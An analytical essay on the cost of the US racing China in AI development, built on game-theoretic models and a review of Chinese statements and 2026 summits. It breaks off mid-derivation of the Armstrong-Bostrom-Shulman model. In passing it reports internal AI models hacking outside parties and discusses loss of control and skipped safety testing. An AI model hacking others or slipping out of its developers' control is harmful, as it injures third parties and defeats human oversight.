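# Costs of racing a rival that would have accepted AI restraint

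## What the mistake is and how its cost is counted

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and each government wants its own country ahead. In 2026 the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic supported coordinated ways to slow the work down. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Trump administration flatly rejected such calls, citing the race against China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China on AI, gave the reason at a public event on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes this remark and notes that it assumes that China will not engage.

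Bessent's remark is a prediction about another government, and governments have often misjudged each other. He may be right, since China's foreign ministry pushed back that same month against the American companies' calls to slow down. The two governments do talk about AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports on a September summit, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a November one, but neither agreement limits the pace of development. The question is what the United States, or any state in its position, loses if the prediction is false.

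### Two ways of being wrong

Racing means a government policy of developing advanced AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of, or overtake, a rival state. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing more narrowly, in terms of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field). On their definition, a racing state prioritizes avoiding anything that would slow its own work and trying to slow its competitors. They write that racing makes sense only if a state believes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who the owner is, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. Bessent's remark concerns the last of these beliefs.

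Restraint is a limit on developing or deploying advanced AI that a state accepts only if its rival does too. A willing rival is one that would have accepted and kept such a limit on terms the other side could have offered. A government that would sign and then cheat is not willing in this sense, nor is one that would sign only in return for concessions nobody could make. A state that must act without knowing which kind of rival it faces can make two kinds of mistake.

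| | The rival is willing | The rival would refuse or cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **The state races** | Mistaken race | Race on a correct belief |
| **The state holds back** | Mutual restraint | Misplaced trust |

No policy rules out both misplaced trust and a mistaken race. A state that always races will never trust a rival wrongly, but it will race by mistake every time the rival would have accepted restraint.

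States can reach the top left cell even if none of them is aggressive. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so both arm. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and note that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. They are hard to tell apart in AI, because a model that finds security holes in its owner's networks, so that the owner can fix them, can find holes in foreign networks just as well. A government that sees its rival building such a model cannot tell which use the rival intends, so it has a reason to build its own.

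A trust dilemma, or stag hunt, is a game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but will race if they expect the other to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) illustrate it in *The Manhattan Trap* with invented payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other side 0. Each side does best by matching the other, since holding back earns 10 rather than 2 when the other holds back, and racing earns 1 rather than 0 when the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so with these payoffs it should hold back if p is above 1/9.

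Advocates of racing usually have a different game in mind, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the advocates' view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. A promise of restraint is worthless by itself in this game, because the side that makes it would do better to break it. A rival would be willing to hold back only if inspections and penalties changed the payoffs. So the dispute over whether the United States is making a mistake about China is partly about which game the two countries are playing.

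### The counting rule

The cost of the mistake is the difference between what the race brings and what would have happened under the limit that the rival would actually have accepted and kept. The comparison includes everything that limit would have allowed to continue, so the baseline is neither a world without AI nor an ideal treaty.

A good deal would have been left going on, because governments are not the only ones competing. The Center for American Progress describes two races at once: American and Chinese laboratories fight for their home markets while Washington and Beijing contend with each other. The commercial baseline is the speed, spending and risk that competition between companies would produce even if the governments were not racing. Whatever the baseline would have produced anyway is no part of the cost. If a company would have built a data centre in order to sell more subscriptions,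 its price is not a consequence of what the Treasury Secretary believed about China. (The baseline contains some caution as well as speed. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside parties; both paused training on their new models, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.)

However, an agreement can lower the baseline if it binds the companies as well as government programmes. It would then remove some of the risk the companies create among themselves, and a state that raced instead of agreeing also loses that reduction. A limit on government programmes alone would leave the baseline unchanged. The size of the loss therefore depends on the terms on offer, and anyone who quotes a figure for it should say which limit they assume.

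Any gains from racing have to be subtracted from the total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that AI under human control could cure diseases and raise growth, and that people would rather have those things sooner. Faster progress might also help safety research, which needs capable systems to study and can use them as researchers.

Some losses are certain and cannot be recovered, such as the money a government has spent on the race and the years in which Chinese and American researchers did not exchange results. Other losses are added risks. A race may raise the probability of war, or of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. The expected loss from an added risk is the rise in probability multiplied by the harm. A state bears that loss even if the catastrophe never happens, much as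 a driver takes a risk by overtaking on a bend whether or not a lorry is coming. Adding the two kinds of loss together requires putting a value on catastrophe, and people's estimates of that value differ by orders of magnitude.

It also matters who bears the losses. The racing state wastes its own public money, but an uncontrolled AI system would harm people in every country, including countries that have no AI programme and had no say in the race. A government that considers only the national interest will leave those people out of its calculation, so it can find a race tolerable even when the race is very bad for everyone else.

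### A model of the choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the loss can be calculated. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. A pause is a temporary halt to make the technology as safe as possible, and after a mutual pause one of the two states still reaches superintelligence first. The value of restraint in the model therefore includes the value of superintelligence arriving safely.

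Four quantities drive the results:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads the other. At zero they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is measured against a safe win and falls on both states, whichever of them caused it. It may exceed 1, which an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow.
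- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is that superintelligence can be built at all. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed settles who wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means that if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Write s for a state's own safety level and r for its rival's. Its expected payoff is then

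P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Racing also improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses. With σ at 0.1, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82% for a state level with its rival.

The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, who were giving opinions about an event without precedent. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The surveys also asked about the arrival of advanced AI as a whole, which already includes competition between companies, so the figure does not measure how much risk a government race adds.

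Depending on the four quantities, the two states find themselves in one of four situations.

| Situation | When it arises | What the states do | Is the rival willing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | C is high for both | Both pause | Yes |
| Trust | C is in a middle range | Both pause or both race, according to what each expects | Yes, if it expects restraint in return |
| Subversion | One side is well ahead and C is moderate | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard is not |
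| Preemption | C is low, above all between near-equals | Both race | Not without penalties for cheating |

The mistaken race that Bessent's remark could produce belongs to the Trust situation, where both states would prefer a mutual pause but a false belief about the rival is enough to make them both race. In Safe Harmony, pausing is better for a state even if its rival races, so a state that raced would be misjudging its own interest. In Preemption, a state that expects its rival to race is correct, unless someone can create an enforceable agreement.

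### A worked example

A simplified case gives an idea of the size of the loss, though nobody has measured the values it uses for W and C. Suppose that the two states are exactly equal, that W is 0.7, meaning that losing safely is worth 0.3 of a win, and that C is 5, meaning that catastrophe is five times as bad as a win is good.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.65. If both race, each has an 85% chance of that same expected payoff and a 15% chance of losing 5, which comes to 0.5525 − 0.75, or about −0.20. The formula in the paper's appendix gives 0.10 for the winner and −0.495 for the loser, which average to the same result, −0.1975. The mistake therefore lowers each state's expected payoff by about 0.85, most of the value of winning the race safely.

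That figure assumes that restraint would have removed all the risk. Suppose instead that competition between companies would have left a 10% chance of catastrophe even if the governments had kept their agreement. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.1 × 5, which is 0.085, and the mistake costs about 0.28. This is two thirds less than the earlier figure, because the companies would have caused that part of the loss anyway. In general, the cost is the risk added by the race multiplied by 5.65 (the 0.65 that a catastrophe destroys plus the 5 it inflicts), so each percentage point of added risk costs about 0.06. If the companies alone would have created the full 15% risk, the governments' race adds no cost of this kind.

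C matters even more than the baseline. The next table gives the payoffs when C is 5 and when it is 1, with σ at 0.1 and no commercial risk. The bottom row shows how confident a state must be that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice.

| | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Both race | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Racing alone | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Pausing alone | −0.22 | 0.27 |
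| Confidence needed to pause | about 5% | about 85% |

Both columns are trust dilemmas, but the reasonable choice differs greatly between them. With C at 5, misplaced trust lowers the payoff only from −0.20 to −0.22, since a catastrophe caused by the rival is as bad as one's own. A government would have to be nearly certain of the other's bad faith to justify racing. With C at 1, pausing alone leaves a government 0.13 worse off than racing, and racing alone is nearly as good as a mutual pause. The government can then reasonably race even against a rival that it thinks will probably hold back. If the rival was in fact willing to pause, the mistake still leaves the government 0.25 worse off, though its decision was reasonable.

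The assumption that the two states are equal also matters, because it can make the rival look more willing to pause than it is. Suppose C stays at 1 but one side has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, which gives it an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard does better to race, since a pause would leave it almost sure to lose. This is Subversion, and an American official who believes that China is behind and not very frightened of losing control could cite it in Bessent's defence. With C at 5 and the same lead, the laggard pauses as well.

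In the model, each side chooses only once, so neither can watch the other for a year and then decide. There is no third option of continuing more carefully. Both states also share a single value of C, and Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about it among the extensions still to be made. The formula has no term for the benefits that a pause delays, so 0.85 is somewhat high even if one accepts the other inputs.

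### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without estimating any probabilities. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and argue that, if those assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to be true the gain in capability has to be very sudden, or others would keep up, and it has to be large enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent.
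2. States are well informed about this, act rationally and care first about their survival. A state that was unaware of the prize would not race for it.
3. A rival that sees such a project nearing completion therefore sees a threat to its existence, and has reason to sabotage, steal or attack. The racer escapes this danger only if the rival has not noticed what superintelligence means (in which case there was no need to race), if the racer can keep a gigantic project secret, or if the rival thinks it may win, which makes the race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.
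4. Losing control of a system that can defeat great powers would be a disaster for the state that built it. The sudden jump in capability that the argument for racing needs is also the condition under which methods of control are most likely to fail, and a race draws people and money away from improving them.
5. Even a controlled superintelligence would hand the few people in charge of it the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could end the liberal democracy that it was supposed to protect.
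6. Both states would therefore rather have mutual restraint than a race. Each has reason to race only if it expects the other to, which is the definition of a trust dilemma.

The argument works against its chosen target, people who say that superintelligence will decide who rules the world. They cannot also say that the rival will do nothing while it is being built, or that an accident with it would be manageable. The argument has less force against people who want a lead in AI for the sake of growth or general military strength. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and hold that a state can pursue that kind of advantage without racing for superintelligence.

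The weak point is the step from "extremely dangerous" to "both would rather not", because a state may value winning enough to race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than catastrophe, it will build. Abraham and colleagues find more generally that states tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying. In June, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* on a Treasury Secretary who seems to rank the dangers this way. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, valuing victory more highly means a lower C, which they measure against a safe win. Between equal states with W at 0.7 and σ at 0.1, racing is the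 better reply even to a rival that pauses once C is below about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These are evidence of worry, but they do not show how much national advantage a president or a general secretary would give up to relieve it. The people who would command a superintelligence may also not see the concentration of power in their own hands as a danger at all.

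The objection also affects how the costs are counted. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the decision to race depends on the 20% estimate of the Chinese threat. If the United States lowered that estimate to 5%, it would stop racing without any change in its values, so a false estimate would have caused the race. But a government that valued victory highly enough would race even if it knew its rival would accept restraint. The Center for American Progress allows for both readings of Bessent's remark: Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation, or it might not. If it would not, the race may still be dangerous and wasteful, but its costs do not come from a mistake about China.

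## What it takes for a rival to be willing, and China's record

Checking Bessent's claim that China won't pause requires first defining what would count as willingness. Several different attitudes can look like willingness, because a government that holds any of them will call for restraint in much the same words.

### Kinds of willingness

| Attitude | What the rival would do | Is it a willing rival? |
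|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Hold back whatever the other side does | Yes |
| Reciprocal | Hold back if the other side does | Yes |
| Only with verification | Hold back if it can check on the other side | Yes, if both can accept some way of checking |
| Only without intrusive verification | Hold back, but keep inspectors out of its laboratories and data centres | Yes, if the other side can make do with less |
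| At a price | Hold back in return for something else, such as an end to chip controls | Yes, if the price is worth paying |
| While behind | Hold back until it has caught up | Only for a limit that expires before then |
| In words alone | Call for restraint, then refuse to sign or cheat | No |

A state that races against a rival willing to accept restraint whatever the state does, as in the Safe Harmony case of Roussel and colleagues' model, did not need a treaty. In the trust dilemma, the rival is willing only if it expects the state to show restraint too. This willingness is more fragile because the rival can lose that trust.

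Disagreement over verification can block a treaty that both governments want. Suppose the United States would trust a treaty only with a minimum level of intrusive inspection, and China would accept inspection only up to a maximum level. They can agree only if the American minimum is no higher than the Chinese maximum. Otherwise, neither government is a willing rival to the other, even if both sincerely favour restraint. Better verification technology lowers the American minimum, so a rival can become willing even if its own preferences stay the same.

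If a rival would accept a limit on AI only in return for a concession, whether it counts as willing depends on which terms the other side "could" have offered. The United States is able to lift its controls on chip exports to China, but that doesn't mean doing so would be wise. A sensible reading is that a state could offer a concession if it would still be better off with the limit and the concession than with the race. What the state would lose by making the concession is then subtracted from its loss from mistakenly racing. Chips are an awkward concession, because any that the United States sold to obtain an agreement would make China faster if the agreement later broke down.

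A government that is willing only while it is behind does not meet the second half of the definition, because it would accept the limit but not keep it. It might still honour a two-year limit if it expected to need three years to catch up. So the length of a limit matters as much as what it forbids.

### Two hard cases

A government may be willing to accept limits on AI while its companies race. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with AGI as a step on the way. Even if the Chinese government would have accepted a limit that year, it is unclear whether China would count as a willing rival.

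China was willing if its government could and would have made Alibaba comply. A state won't keep a limit it can't enforce at home, so willingness has to include both the power and the intention to bind companies. Beijing has the power. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before they offer the public generative AI services that could shape opinion. Alibaba's roadmap shows what the company does when nobody limits it, which is weak evidence about what the government would do under an agreement. It would be much stronger evidence if the government had ordered the plan, or relied on its success so heavily that no regulator would dare to stop it. The same test applies to America. An observer in Beijing would have been wrong to infer American willingness from OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for a slowdown.

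The second hard case is a rival that was willing before the race began but is not willing now. What matters is whether it was willing when the other state chose to race. If the race itself hardened the rival, the state that started it is now right that the rival is unwilling, but only because of its own earlier mistake, so the later losses should be attributed to that mistake. If the rival changed for other reasons, such as catching up or acquiring a new leader, any agreement would probably have broken down at that point anyway, and later losses don't count. A Chinese refusal in 2026 would therefore not prove that China would have refused in 2023, and a friendly speech from 2023 is poor evidence of whether China is willing in 2026.

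### What China has said and done

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a collection of favourable statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI made the collection to support a case, and it is useful if read with that purpose in mind.

China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". That October the foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials use for measures such as the American chip controls. The Initiative contains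 no limit that another government could have signed, but it is compatible with China being willing to accept restraint if its rivals did too. The complaint about coercive measures suggests that China may want concessions in return.

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. The Chinese side had again linked safety to chips, but its objection did not amount to a demand for chips in return for concessions on safety, and nobody is known to have asked whether China would make that trade.

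In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is restraint in the strict sense, a mutual limit on how the two states deploy AI, and it is some evidence that China is willing to accept limits if the United States does too, even without intrusive verification. But the agreement is very narrow. Each government gave up little, since neither had much reason to want a machine to launch its missiles, and neither can check whether the other is complying.

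At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In July Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, while the foreign ministry called for a widely recognised safety framework in an action plan. These proposals could come from a government that would accept rules made in a forum where it has many friends, or from one that mainly wanted influence over poorer countries' AI policies. The organisation would help its members cooperate and share the technology, but China did not propose that it cap what the leading laboratories may build.

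China's domestic rules are a different kind of evidence, because they impose costs on Chinese companies and China adopted them without asking other countries to reciprocate. Besides the filing requirement, a national standards committee issued an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 to give more weight to loss of control. China also set up its own counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in 2025. One of the counterpart's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. These steps are some evidence of unconditional willingness, since Beijing regulates AI for its own reasons. However, much of the binding regulation covers what chatbots may say about politics, which has little to do with the pace of development. The safety framework is nonbinding, and Yao and his colleagues only advise the government.

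Xi himself has become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Washington in September, he said that AI development must stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this openness to boundaries with Trump's long-standing opposition to guardrails. Xi's words are consistent with every attitude in the table, including the last, but they do show that the Chinese leadership knows of the danger and considers it worth mentioning.

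The Chinese state also spends heavily to catch up. Its 2017 development plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2024 it started a third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan. This spending is weak evidence that China would refuse a limit, because a trailing state that would accept one might well spend the same way while nobody has offered it one. However, the spending may have made relaxing export controls a weaker incentive. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, relaxing the controls would now win less restraint than it might have in 2023.

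China also declined to join the non-binding declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain in February 2026. This counts against unconditional willingness to accept restraint, at least in military matters. The United States declined too, so the refusal is consistent with a state that holds back only when its rival does. It is also weak evidence against the view that Beijing will sign any harmless-sounding text about AI safety.

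The most direct evidence against China's willingness is that its foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown in September. Those calls came from competitors of Chinese companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a security risk. Refusing to slow down at the suggestion of a company that wants to stay ahead is quite different from refusing a mutual limit offered by the US government. Still, Beijing had a good opportunity to say it was eager for a limit on the pace of development, and did not take it.

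### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May meeting led to a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and officials then took up AI through the trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York shortly before the Washington summit, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. That explains why both governments afterwards spoke of a "next" meeting in November.

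On 24 September, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces the post. If Trump was reporting what Chinese negotiators had told him, the post is evidence that China was not asking for limits in private. But he opposed limits himself and had reason to present China as agreeing with him, and Xi did not sound satisfied with the status quo when he spoke about human control the same day.

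The White House published the results late the following night. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to systems beyond human ability.) Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. Two days later a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain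 exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In New York in early November, Bessent said he wanted to discuss "super intelligence" with China around the Shenzhen summit, including risk warnings and norms for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The incident channel was still being built. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he expected to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, and that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither. On paper, the American side had the more specific safety agenda, even though its president was resisting rules. However, the omission doesn't show that China refused to discuss these topics, and checks before release fall far short of limiting what a laboratory may train.

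Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The meeting itself took place on 19 November, and the accounts of it do not match:

- Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that would control AI, a contrast with Xi that EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) draws out.
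- Bessent said a day later that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not conduct major military actions autonomously.
- The official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for coordination against the security risks of AI and for human control over it. It mentions neither the guardrails nor a military agreement.

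If Bessent's version is accurate, the military agreement extends the 2024 nuclear statement to a much wider class of weapons and decisions. It would be further evidence that both sides are willing to limit deployment, though, like the 2024 statement, it has no verification. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Only one side has described it in public, so it is hard to hold the other side to it.

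There is no public sign that the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. A week later, after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next dialogue was still scheduled for November, and he reported no result. By 5 December neither government appears to have announced that it had held or cancelled the round. Officials may have met quietly, or they may regard the discussions in Shenzhen as the round, in which case it produced the undefined guardrails and the military agreement that Bessent described. The next known occasion for talks is a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

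In all of these talks, neither side is known to have offered to limit the pace of AI development or the capabilities of new models, so the talks have not tested whether China would accept such a limit. They have shown that China will discuss incidents and may accept limits on military use.

### Who says there is a race

Some researchers think the question has been put the wrong way round, because the idea of a race came from America. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, makes this claim and treats technology companies and other technology actors as power brokers in the supposed contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites that work and gives examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project,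 the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing "geopolitical rivals". Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Companies that want less regulation and more public support have an interest in the story that China would never hold back. That is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it does not make the story false. A Chinese company has a roadmap to superintelligence, and that evidence did not come from American lobbyists. The claim about the narrative is more relevant to how Washington came to believe the story than to whether it is true.

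Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They recommend that the United States improve safety, both alone and in cooperation with others, and avoid provoking a race. The words "not yet" and "appear" make their judgement of China tentative and limited to the present. Even if it is right, whether China would be willing to accept restraint depends on why it isn't racing.

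China's leaders might fear losing control of AI, which would make them fully willing to accept restraint. They might instead think superintelligence is a distant fantasy and care more about robots and factories. In that case they would give up little by signing a limit on superintelligence, but they would also see little reason to accept inspections to enforce it. Or they might be racing as fast as their chips allow, but so slowly that from outside they don't appear to be racing. Bessent thinks Chinese chip-makers are "probably many years behind", and if chips are what holds China back, its government could be willing only until they improve. American policy should be very different in each of these cases, but the public record does not clearly show which one is true.

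### What a trailing state's words are worth

Sceptics reply to most of the statements above that a trailing state loses nothing by calling for restraint. If the leader ignores the call, the trailing state looks responsible, and if the leader slows down, the gap closes. China would therefore make the same statements whether it was sincere or intended to cheat.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an American official initially sees a 30% chance that China is willing to accept restraint. A willing China would call for restraint with a probability of 95%, and an unwilling one with a probability of 80%, since speeches require no sacrifice. By Bayes' rule, hearing the speeches should raise the official's estimate only to 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 34%. Now suppose instead that China makes a real sacrifice, such as delaying its companies' models for safety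 tests, which a willing China would do with a probability of 60% and an unwilling one with a probability of 20%. That would raise the estimate from 30% to about 56%. It would take many speeches to raise it as much, especially if they repeated each other.

The sceptics are largely right about the speeches. Their claim that a trailing state has nothing to lose from restraint is less convincing, because that depends on the limit. A cap on the most capable models binds the leader first and lets the other side catch up until it reaches the cap too. A freeze on both sides would keep the trailing state in second place, which is why the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model often prefers to race. Proposing a freeze would therefore be risky for China, at least if there were some chance that Washington would agree. In the official statements in MIRI's collection, China never proposes one. It asks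 for frameworks, institutions, monitoring and human control, which are less risky to propose.

In the earlier worked example, a government needed to be about 5% or about 85% sure that its rival would actually pause, depending on how bad catastrophe would be. A reciprocally willing rival pauses only if it trusts the other side, so the official's 34% should be lowered somewhat before comparing it with these thresholds. Even then, it is probably well above what a government very afraid of losing control would require, while a less frightened government would require much more than 56%. An American official can therefore accept everything the sceptics say about Chinese speeches and still think that the United States should offer a limit.

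China's response to an offer would also be better evidence of its willingness than any speech. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed AI's value for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together. Smaller proposals face less of this difficulty. If the United States proposed common tests before release, with a delay for any model that failed, China would have to accept possible delays for its own companies, bargain over the terms, or refuse, and each answer would help show what kind of rival it is. Bessent's plan to discuss model testing comes closest to such a proposal, and China has not publicly responded to it.

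## Shortened safety testing and the risk of losing control

If the United States races by mistake, one of the first things it may lose is time to make its AI systems safe. Developers have to test whether a new system is dangerous and whether they can control it, and a developer that fears a rival has a reason to test less. The loss is hard to measure because much of the hurry comes from competition among American companies, which would have happened anyway.

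### How racing cuts into safety work

Much safety testing happens between the end of a model's training and its release. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and for a tendency to deceive people or ignore instructions. The developer then retrains the model or adds safeguards, and ideally the testers repeat their tests. If the developer sets its release date around a rival's plans, it has to shorten or skip the last steps, including the check on whether the fixes worked.

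More capable models also need more checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. Anyone can judge a chatbot's short answer in seconds, but checking a long piece of work by an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself, takes far longer. A company that deploys such agents unchecked keeps the profit and shares the risk with everyone else, so competition favours companies that check less. The theory is about the whole economy, but it also applies to AI developers because agents now write most of their code.

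Companies can also move people and computing power from safety to capabilities. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never came close to receiving it and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Resources sometimes move the other way, as when Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026.

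Secrecy also weakens safety testing, because a developer that worries about theft shows its models and methods to fewer outsiders, and outsiders are the only testers with no stake in an early release.

Finally, governments can put rules aside. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state should minimise rules on its developers because outrunning the rival matters more than any risk the rules would reduce. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Companies have used the same argument. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

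Rivalry with China can produce rules as well as remove them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But export controls only restrict who may use a model and don't require its developer to be able to control it.

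### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first put this argument in mathematical form. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

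A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each team knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race.

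1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D.
2. If the second team does this, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D.
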